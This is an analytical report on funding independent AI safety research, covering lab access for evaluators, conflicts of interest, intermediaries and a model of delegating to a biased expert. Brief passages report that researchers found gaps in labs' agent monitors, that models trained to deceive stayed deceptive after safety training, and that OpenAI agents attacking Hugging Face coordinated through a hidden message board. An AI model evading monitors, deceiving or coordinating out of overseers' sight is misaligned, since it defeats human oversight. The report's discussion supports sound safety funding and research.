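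Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

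METR accepts no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors pay for the work and Anthropic provides the access, so the donors did not have to give Anthropic anything.

METR had already shown what outsiders can do with this kind of access. In March 2026, a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR saw non-public material and concluded in its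 original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. These results also weaken the argument from expertise, since people outside the labs found problems in the labs' own safety work.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under weaker terms than METR's. It has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio normally publishes its own assessment alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, but Anthropic could block publication. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

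This kind of access depends on the lab's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A funder should read the publication agreement before paying for such work.

### Working on open-weight models

Researchers can avoid asking a lab for permission by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. They can retrain these models and study their inner workings, as Chen and colleagues did with small ones in their main experiments.

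The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* more recently estimated wider gaps in some areas, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on assembling furniture.

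A delay of a few months makes little difference to much of this research, because deception and sycophancy already occur in small models and a study can easily take longer than four months. The delay matters more when a dangerous behaviour first appears in the newest closed models. By the time an open-weight model behaves the same way, customers may have been using the closed ones for months. Results from an open-weight model may also not hold for Claude or GPT, because their developers use different data and training methods.

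### Research that still needs a lab

Even with outside evaluators and open-weight models, some safety research has to happen inside a lab or with its close cooperation:

- **Changing how an unreleased frontier model is trained.** Anthropic gave METR access to assess risks. An experiment like the one on the early version of Opus 4.8 also requires permission to retrain the model, and probably help from the company's engineers.
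- **Studying a frontier model's architecture.** Anthropic withholds this even from METR's team, although it says it may share details when the stakes justify it.
- **Running very large experiments.** Repeated training at the scale of the newest models would cost more than most funders could pay.
- **Catching failures during a lab's internal use of a model.** Outsiders can investigate these failures only if the lab invites them, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.
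- **Building a proven method into a commercial model.** Outsiders can design the method and publish evidence for it, but only the company can change its product.

Researchers can do theoretical work, develop new safety tests and do interpretability research on open-weight models without a frontier lab. The Alignment Project's topics include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI considers independent teams essential for conceptual and exploratory research, partly because these teams' ideas may not fit any one company's plans.

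Labs also keep an advantage in judging proposals because they know about their own unpublished failures. METR's team may learn that Anthropic tried and abandoned an approach, but its confidentiality agreement could prevent the team from warning a funder who is about to pay for the same work. The funder could ask Anthropic directly, but the company could decline to answer.

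## The case for funding independent researchers

A lab may know which approaches have already failed, but it has commercial reasons to prefer some projects over others. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) argues that labs have an incentive to choose safety work that improves their finances over work that would be best for the world. Labs may also play down catastrophic risks, or overestimate their ability to handle them, because they sell products in a competitive market. ARM Fund has an interest in this conclusion because it raises money for grants to researchers outside the labs.

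OpenAI has the opposite interest but accepts part of the argument. In February 2026, when announcing a donation to the Alignment Project, it wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". An organisation has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others by working on it. A lab's researchers might be better at theory than a university's, but time they spend on theory is time not spent on experiments that only a lab can run. OpenAI therefore proposes that labs focus on those experiments while independent teams do conceptual and theoretical work, including research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

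This division of labour also suits OpenAI, because its list of work for outsiders does not include looking for faults in the labs' own models. ARM Fund considers finding such faults one of the main reasons to pay people outside the labs, since they may be more comfortable saying that a lab is acting irresponsibly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, similarly said of the labs that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves" (interview quoted in TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026).

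### Research that labs have little reason to pay for

Some safety research is good for business. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work out which other kinds of safety research help a company commercially. They took 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by topic, and asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

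Fifty of the 80 papers were about human feedback or interpretability. Only one was about "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. Delaney and colleagues did not expect labs to become much more interested in this work. It could alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. If an accident followed, the research could also help show in court that the company had known about the danger.

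They made the same prediction for safety by design, which looks for ways to build AI that is safer from the start and was the subject of two papers. Such systems might at first be less capable than ordinary ones. They found no papers on multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to assign blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

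Some of this research could show that a lab should slow down. In one model-organism experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. A lab that found the same problem in its next product would have reason to delay the release until somebody developed a better method. The delay would reduce the lab's revenue but not an independent group's. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) extends the argument to products already on sale, whose harms a lab may prefer not to investigate or publicise. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that even without such a conflict, research with no obvious way to make money will always struggle to compete for resources inside a company.

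The best example of outsiders filling a gap is AI control, Redwood Research's work on procedures that work even if a model tries to subvert them. Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on it. According to Coefficient Giving, which supported Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up the work.

The paper count is only rough evidence of neglect, since it leaves out unpublished research. It also missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Arthur Conmy checked the entries in the field he knew and commented under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data was probably fairly noisy. Delaney and colleagues' analysis also left out the values of the labs' leaders and employees, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

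A neglected topic can also become popular. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced a funding call worth up to $10 million, funded with several partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* says independent and academic researchers could apply for up to $1 million each. TNW reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later coordinated through a hidden message board. A lab was already funding multi-agent safety before that attack, though it was paying outsiders to do the research.

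ARM Fund's list of neglected topics was questionable from early on. It includes adversarial robustness, which means making models behave reliably when someone tries to trick them, but Delaney and colleagues counted ten lab papers on robustness. A funder should check what labs are working on now before funding a topic on the grounds that labs neglect it.

Labs sometimes support slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in September 2026, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But an industry-wide slowdown harms a lab less than a delay that its own research forces on it alone, so the incentive problem remains.

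### Different groups make different mistakes

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Suppose that one approach has a 20% chance of success. If five teams all pursue it and it is wrong, all five fail, so the chance of success stays at about 20%. If the five teams pursue different approaches, each with its own separate 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

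In practice, different approaches often share an assumption, such as that developers will keep building AI in roughly the way they do now. Suppose this assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 40% chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 46%. These invented numbers show why a funder should consider what the teams assume as well as how many there are.

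A single lab tends to have one research agenda, one set of models and one management team. OpenAI gives this as a reason to support outside researchers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that other funders make different bets from the labs.

Independent groups may be less varied than their number suggests. Coefficient Giving funds many of them, and it says that other donors could correct its blind spots. The groups and the labs also recruit from the same training programmes. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. People who learned from the same mentors may make the same mistakes wherever they work. The foundation would therefore gain more from backing a team with different assumptions than from adding another team to a popular agenda.

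### People the labs do not hire

Funding independent groups can also create jobs for people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn argued this in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after starting Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. He had seen labs, nonprofits and training programmes reject many applicants he thought capable, and guessed that there were two to 20 times as many such people as places for them. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within about a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that starting Apollo had biased him.

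If he was right, even a failed organisation takes little safety work away from the field, because many of its employees would otherwise have done none. Some might have taken jobs making AI more capable. Hobbhahn also responded to the objection that new groups would keep talented people away from the labs' safety teams. He said that labs offer more money, status and computing power and could probably hire anyone they wanted.

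Independent researchers are also cheaper. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a fundraising argument for the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly 10 person-years of independent research and career transitions. At that rate, the foundation's $10 million would buy about 100 person-years, compared with about 16 at a lab. This compares only cost, not results, since the people at the lab would mostly be more experienced and better equipped.

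Others doubted that the field needed more organisations. Ben West commented under Hobbhahn's post that most people able to found an organisation could probably achieve more as managers in an existing one. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in another online discussion that the funder had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. There may have been plenty of capable people but few with both a good plan and the skills to lead a team. *AI safety undervalues founders* offers one explanation, that the field often gives researchers higher pay and status than founders.

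Hobbhahn made his estimate before most of the recent growth in funding, so it may no longer hold. This year Manifund reported 581 applications for 33 grants, which suggests that demand for money still exceeds supply, but these figures don't show how many of the applicants were good. Apollo has done well, and CNBC names it among the small groups whose help Anthropic and OpenAI now want. But Apollo is a single success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how a typical new group would do.

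### How independent groups depend on labs

An independent group may still need a lab's permission to examine its models, and help from the lab's employees to understand what it finds. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

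A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic in two years also has a reason to go easy on it today. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that outside assessors may rely on contracts from a single AI company, own its shares or later take a job there, and that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management. A funder can ask grantees to disclose their shareholdings and job negotiations, and can offer salaries for several years, but it cannot match what the labs pay. According to Hobbhahn, the big labs typically hire the people with enough experience to lead a research programme.

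Independent groups also have much less computing power than frontier labs. Hobbhahn estimated in 2023 that a group with under about $50 million probably could not train a model close to the frontier. He meant this as reassurance that new groups would not speed up the AI race, but the same lack of money limits the experiments they can do. Open-weight models reduce the problem for research that does not need the newest systems.

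Safety funding may increasingly come from lab shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's share sale, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining the labs will shrink too. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's established donors are also heavily invested in AI. One commenter on a draft thought this might be fine, because safety funding would matter less if the industry had collapsed.

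A foundation whose wealth comes from elsewhere would be a steadier source of money. It would also make the groups less reliant on one donor. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees don't want any single funder to provide most of their income.

### Policy advocacy before research

Some people in the field think donors should fund policy advocacy before technical research. They argue that companies can ignore safety methods that take time or money until the law requires them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports part of this argument, concluding that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. But advocates need evidence to persuade regulators, and the model-organism experiments that labs have reason to avoid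 could provide some. The hypothetical foundation's programme officers, who come from public health, might be better at judging policy campaigns than machine-learning proposals, although US law restricts foundation funding for lobbying.

### Choosing without expertise

If the foundation still wants to fund technical research, it has to choose between groups it cannot judge. It could begin with small grants and renew only the successful ones. Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. The foundation could give eight teams $500,000 each and keep the remaining $6 million for those that did best. In *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023), ARM Fund counts what funders could learn from a grant as one of its benefits, and warns that a researcher who does good work with $100,000 may not be able to use millions productively. Open Philanthropy's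 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which planned to spend about $40 million over five months, also invited proposals ranging from small sums for using commercial AI models to the cost of starting an organisation.

Small grants limit the losses, but somebody still has to judge the results after six months. A funder without expertise can look for signs that experts value the work, such as a government institute using a group's safety test or an experienced funder offering to share the cost. Good theoretical research may show no such signs for years, so staged grants work worst for the research that OpenAI thinks outsiders should do. Ajeya Cotra, then in charge of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, commented under Hobbhahn's post that giving new organisations their first funding often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy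 set a higher bar for such grants than for funding the same person's training or academic research.

The foundation could also pay outside experts to review each proposal. But many of the best-qualified reviewers work for a lab or compete with the applicants for grants, and some will favour work that resembles their own. Using several reviewers with different employers and views would help, as long as the foundation asked them where they disagreed.

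The most thorough solution is to hire technical staff. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that grant-makers need to know the field, spot talented people and pick out what matters in a complex proposal, and that too few people can do this. Even Open Philanthropy struggled to find such people. In September 2023, Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical research grants, and she had held off inviting open applications because she would not have had time to read them.

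A small foundation that wanted to hire an experienced grant-maker would have to compete with much larger funders. It would also have to judge the candidates, although that is easier than judging research because other experts can assess each candidate's past grants. It would then rely on one person's judgement to spend its entire $10 million.

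## The case for an expert grant-maker that is not a lab

The foundation could instead delegate to an intermediary that employs specialists to evaluate research proposals. It would then get expert judgement without giving the decision to a company that the research might embarrass.

An intermediary also sees far more proposals than a small funder does. If the foundation picks the best two of ten applications, it cannot tell whether all ten were weak. A grant-maker that has ranked several hundred proposals can compare each one with the rest of the field and use an extra $1 million to fund the next projects on its list.

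The foundation still has to trust the intermediary, though. Some intermediaries take money from labs, and others depend on donors who own lab shares.

### How the Alignment Project chooses

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Unlike the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages for the labs, the project has a government body make most of the funding decisions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed it from the start, along with public bodies in Britain and Canada and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several others joined in February 2026 and helped raise the total to £27 million, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the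 total.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how the first round would work:

1. Applicants sent in a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute scored the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101.
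3. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a "research sponsor" assigned by the institute.
4. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals. The sponsors who had helped to write them did not sit on the panel.
5. Each backer could also review and score the applications by its own criteria before the final decisions.
6. The institute pays the winners monthly, after they report on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report.

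Sixty projects won funding, and £27 million spread over them gives an average grant of £450,000.

Keeping the sponsors off the panel was sensible, because people who have spent four weeks improving a proposal tend to like it. The first cut was probably much cruder, because the timetable allowed only one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If the institute kept to it, its assessors read more than 100 outlines a day and rejected about 700 in total.

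OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could afford. At the average grant size, its contribution paid for about 12 projects. The dates support OpenAI's account, since the institute had planned to make its decisions by 19 November 2025, three months before it announced the contribution. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that also backs the fund, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

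The rules still let a lab influence which projects are chosen, because each backer may score applications. Anthropic was a backer before the first application arrived, so it could have scored applications. There is no public sign that any lab favoured or blocked a project, but the UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have published the scores. Backers can also set their own contract terms, according to the institute's *How to apply*, so a new funder should ask whether any of those terms restrict what researchers can publish.

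Some of the seven expert advisers the UK AI Security Institute lists for the fund also have ties to labs. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers' published role is to guide the fund's research focus. Nothing suggests that Bengio helped decide on LawZero's application, but a careful funder would still ask whether he stepped aside.

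An intermediary that doesn't sell AI can still have reasons to stay on good terms with companies that do. In a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the British government presented alignment research as a way to build public trust and encourage people to adopt AI. The institute also has priority access to the labs' best models, which it would not want to lose, though neither fact shows bias.

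For now, the foundation cannot simply add its $10 million to the fund. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute later closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The foundation could ask about the 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win. Some probably failed on merit, but experts have already read them, and the institute may know which it would have funded with more money.

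### A precedent from air pollution

US regulators and vehicle makers have paid for research together since 1980, through the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), who was HEI's president, traced the institute to a 1977 law that required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each side produced science to defend its own position. Their leaders decided to create a research body that both sides would trust.

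The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), but after that they have little say over individual studies. The board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. One picks projects by competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities, and the *HEI Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) lets them comment on a draft call for proposals. It also strongly discourages committee members from applying for HEI's money. HEI takes no positions on public policy, because its board worries that people would then read later findings as support for a view HEI already held.

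The Alignment Project gives its backers more room to take part in selection:

| | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Usually half from the EPA and half from vehicle makers | Governments, philanthropies, investors and technology companies, with about a fifth from OpenAI |
| Choice of projects | A committee that the sponsors do not appoint | A panel of experts, but each backer may also score applications |
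| Review of results | A separate committee of scientists | The institute's project team |
| Publication | HEI publishes every result with a critical commentary | Researchers must submit a final report, but the guidance contains no promise to publish it |

A dispute over air pollution limits put HEI's rules to a hard test in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study in 1993, after following 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the researchers linked the difference to fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set new limits in 1997. Car makers were among the industries that spent heavily to discredit the science and defeat the limits, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012). This is Harvard's account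 of a dispute it was part of, but the dispute was public and reached Congress.

Critics demanded the raw data, which Harvard had promised participants to keep confidential. As a compromise, Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute. An expert panel then chose a team led from the University of Ottawa through a competition. The team audited the records, repeated the original calculations and tried other methods. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) put the increase in deaths at 28%, close to Harvard's 26%. For a much larger study by the American Cancer Society, it found an increase of 18%, compared with the original 17%.

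The team also found that the link grew weaker when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and that sulphur dioxide appeared to be associated with deaths as well. HEI reported these doubts and concluded that the main finding stood, though an institute that wanted to please car makers could have made the doubts its main message. The companies that paid for HEI did not review the report before publication.

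Vehicle makers kept funding the Health Effects Institute (HEI) afterwards. Its *HEI Sponsors* lists Ford, General Motors and Toyota, along with Open Philanthropy. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records $25 million in EPA funding for 2015 to 2020, so if the companies matched it, HEI had roughly $10 million a year. HEI has also continued to publish unwelcome results. RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below Current* (2022) describes an HEI study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even where the air met the legal standard.

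HEI is good evidence that companies can pay for research without controlling the findings, but AI labs differ from vehicle makers. The law already required vehicle makers to test their emissions, so a joint institute helped them with work they could not avoid. The labs support the Alignment Project voluntarily and can stop. A regulator also pays about half of HEI's costs, which makes it harder for the industry to shut the institute down by withdrawing.

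Air pollution is also easier than AI to study without the industry's help. Anyone can measure the air in Ohio, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless the lab agrees. Fine particles come from power stations, steelworks and every brand of car, so the Six Cities finding did not single out one sponsor, whereas a test showing that one lab's model deceives its users would single out that lab. Harvard waited three years for HEI's answer, and a lab might replace the model being tested several times in that period.

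The foundation could still use HEI's rules as a model. It could offer money to an AI fund on condition that labs give up their right to score applications and that the fund publishes every final report.

### Regranting and shared grants

Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants and leaves the donor to make them, so the foundation could reject any project it disliked. A funder that would rather make a single decision can give to a pooled fund that regrants the money. Coefficient Giving refers donors to Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which operate independently of it.

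The foundation could also help fund a group that Coefficient Giving already supports. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, which was set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If the group wants no more than half of its income from Good Ventures and has reached that limit, $1 million from the foundation would let it accept about $1 million more from Good Ventures. The group would then gain about $2 million, but the field as a whole might gain less, because Good Ventures might otherwise have spent its share on a different safety project.

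In 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants Good Ventures would make with a little more money. On that estimate, the foundation's $10 million would do as much good as $20 million to $50 million from Good Ventures. One reason is that Good Ventures does not fund some work, such as certain conservative groups' research on AI policy, which leaves good opportunities for other donors. But a foundation without experts cannot check the estimate, which Coefficient Giving published when it was trying to attract donors and before it expanded its own spending a great deal.

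Experts can also be wrong for years. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety work and described itself as "playing catch-up". Its mistakes affect the whole field, because its 2025 commitments to safety equaled about 60% of Manifund's estimate for all funders that year. A donor who followed only Coefficient Giving's advice would have made the same mistake. AISTOF was already funding technical work independently, and Coefficient Giving later said it was glad of this.

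A donor who takes all of Coefficient Giving's recommendations will share its blind spots. The foundation could split its $10 million between two intermediaries that have different donors and disagree about priorities. This would take more staff time, but no single intermediary's mistake would affect the whole budget.

### Donors who own lab shares

An intermediary that takes no money from labs may still depend on their success. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes estimated the holding's value at $500 million in November 2025, and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, a share that would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises what is known about the holding.

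Moskovitz has confirmed that he and his wife hold all their Anthropic shares through their foundation, and said they get no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. It is still unclear which legal entity owns them. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments together and does not list Anthropic by name.

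Moskovitz may not get richer when Anthropic does well, but his foundation has more to give away. If its Anthropic shares are worth $7 billion, a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $700 million, twice what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Coefficient Giving's policy of donating its own AI shares to a malaria charity does not remove this conflict, because the Anthropic shares belong to the foundation, a separate organisation. The foundation could remove the conflict by selling them, which should become easier now that Anthropic is a listed company.

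Nobody has shown that the shares changed a grant, but some people in the field expect donors with Anthropic wealth to favor technical research, which the company also likes, over campaigns to slow AI down. A funder could check for this by comparing what an intermediary supports with what it rejects, but intermediaries rarely publish their rejections.

The donor Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, but the size of his current stake does not seem to be public. Before joining a programme that he supports, a funder could ask how many shares in labs he still holds and whether he has a say in individual grants.

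Such conflicts may soon be much more common. Berger told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. TNW, which reported on the interview, cautioned that the figure was a model projection and that TNW had not verified Coefficient Giving's internal expectations. Anthropic has since gone public, but the forecast also depends on OpenAI doing so.

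The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause, and AI safety might get very little of it. Even 5% would be $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's estimate for the entire field in 2026. Intermediaries would then be advising many donors whose wealth came from the companies the research examines.

### METR's rules and its critics

METR, the nonprofit that now has evaluators inside Anthropic, has tried to avoid this problem by refusing money from labs. It says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. But labs give it substantial free use of their models. METR could probably pay for ordinary use from its $71 million in commitments, but donations can't buy access to unreleased models.

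METR's policy on donors is looser. METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", but this aim does not exclude people who own lab shares. In September 2026, Substack writer Kevin Bass attacked METR's funding in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic suspiciously positive reviews. He also alleged that the same money pays for frightening journalism about AI, and that this journalism raises the value of Anthropic's shares. He called for Congress to investigate. Protos reported his claims without checking them.

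Some of these links are on record. Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares, and Coefficient Giving has paid $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving provided most of its funding as of 2025, but says it does not let donors control its reporting. Protos gives no figure for any payment from Coefficient Giving to METR. Moskovitz's and Berger's statements are about who owns the shares, and METR's policy is about direct payments from labs, so they don't settle whether a donor with lab shares could affect METR's work indirectly. One critic also pointed to the marriage of Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, a relationship that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017.

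The claim about positive reviews is the easiest to test, and METR's record counts against it. METR reported flaws in Anthropic's monitoring and risk report, which an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have had good reason to withhold. Donors could still influence METR in less visible ways, such as which risks it studies first, so a funder should ask for a list of METR's largest donors and any lab shares they hold.

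Anthropic may have more influence over METR than any donor does. The agreement giving METR inside access to Anthropic lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic can decide not to renew it. If it didn't renew, METR's donors could still pay its staff but could not restore their access.

### The OpenAI Foundation

With Moskovitz and METR, critics have to trace the connection between donor and lab through several organisations, but the OpenAI Foundation's connection is direct. The Foundation states that it is a charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT, and holds a stake in it. The stake is roughly a quarter of the company, which would be worth more than $200 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

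The Foundation has begun to give money away on a large scale. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. It has also made a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to resilience and curing diseases.

Later in 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That sum covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as model safety, the part closest to AI safety research. Zaremba did not name the recipients. In November, none of the ten headlines on the Foundation's news page announced a model-safety grant.

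The OpenAI Foundation's board makes the final choice of grants. A programme officer will look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants to the board, according to the job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. In August 2026, the Foundation was still trying to hire this "founding grantmaker" for a salary of $220,000 to $300,000. The hypothetical foundation might have to offer the same for an expert of its own. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the whole resilience programme.

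The Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Paul Christiano, the Foundation director who once advised Open Philanthropy, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company.

Suppose a team asks the Foundation to fund a search for dangerous faults in OpenAI's models. The board that would decide on the grant also controls the company and is responsible for its safety practices. If the team's findings reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it expects to invest in all its programmes in a year. No other funder in the field has such a large and direct conflict of interest.

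The same structure could make the research more useful. If the team found a serious fault, the Foundation's directors could make the company deal with it, whereas Coefficient Giving or a British institute could only ask it to. The Foundation also plans to give its safety grantees AI resources in addition to money. Zaremba's essay supports independent institutions that evaluate model safety, so the Foundation has at least said it intends to pay for scrutiny.

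There is no evidence that the Foundation has rejected a project in order to protect OpenAI. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding any, because the Foundation has published neither its model-safety grants nor the applications it turned down. It could reduce the suspicion that it favors OpenAI by following HEI and letting scientists it does not appoint choose which research on OpenAI's own models it funds. OpenAI has already accepted a similar arrangement, on a much smaller scale, with its grant to the Alignment Project.

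## How much bias a funder should accept in exchange for expertise

Every candidate for the hypothetical foundation's $10 million has some bias. A lab has products to protect, and an independent researcher may favour projects that resemble her own. Economists have a simple model of when it is still worth letting a biased expert decide. They often trace the theory to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). As Ball and Gao explain in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), a funder can use an expert's private information only by giving the expert some freedom, which she can use to serve her own interests.

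### When delegating beats guessing

Suppose the foundation wants to set aside part of its $10 million for interpretability. The right amount could be anything from nothing to $5 million, and the foundation considers every amount in that range equally likely. An expert at a lab knows the right amount but always wants to spend somewhat more, because the lab also benefits from the research.

In the standard version of the model, the right amount to spend is a number θ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $5 million here. The foundation's loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and θ, so one large mistake is worse than two mistakes half the size. The expert prefers θ + b, where b is her bias.

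If the foundation decides alone, its best guess is the middle of the range, $2.5 million. Its average loss is then the variance of θ:

∫₀¹ (θ − ½)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If the foundation delegates, the expert always spends θ + b, so the loss is b². Delegating is better when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. The foundation should therefore prefer this expert to its own guess even if she overspends by $1.4 million every time.

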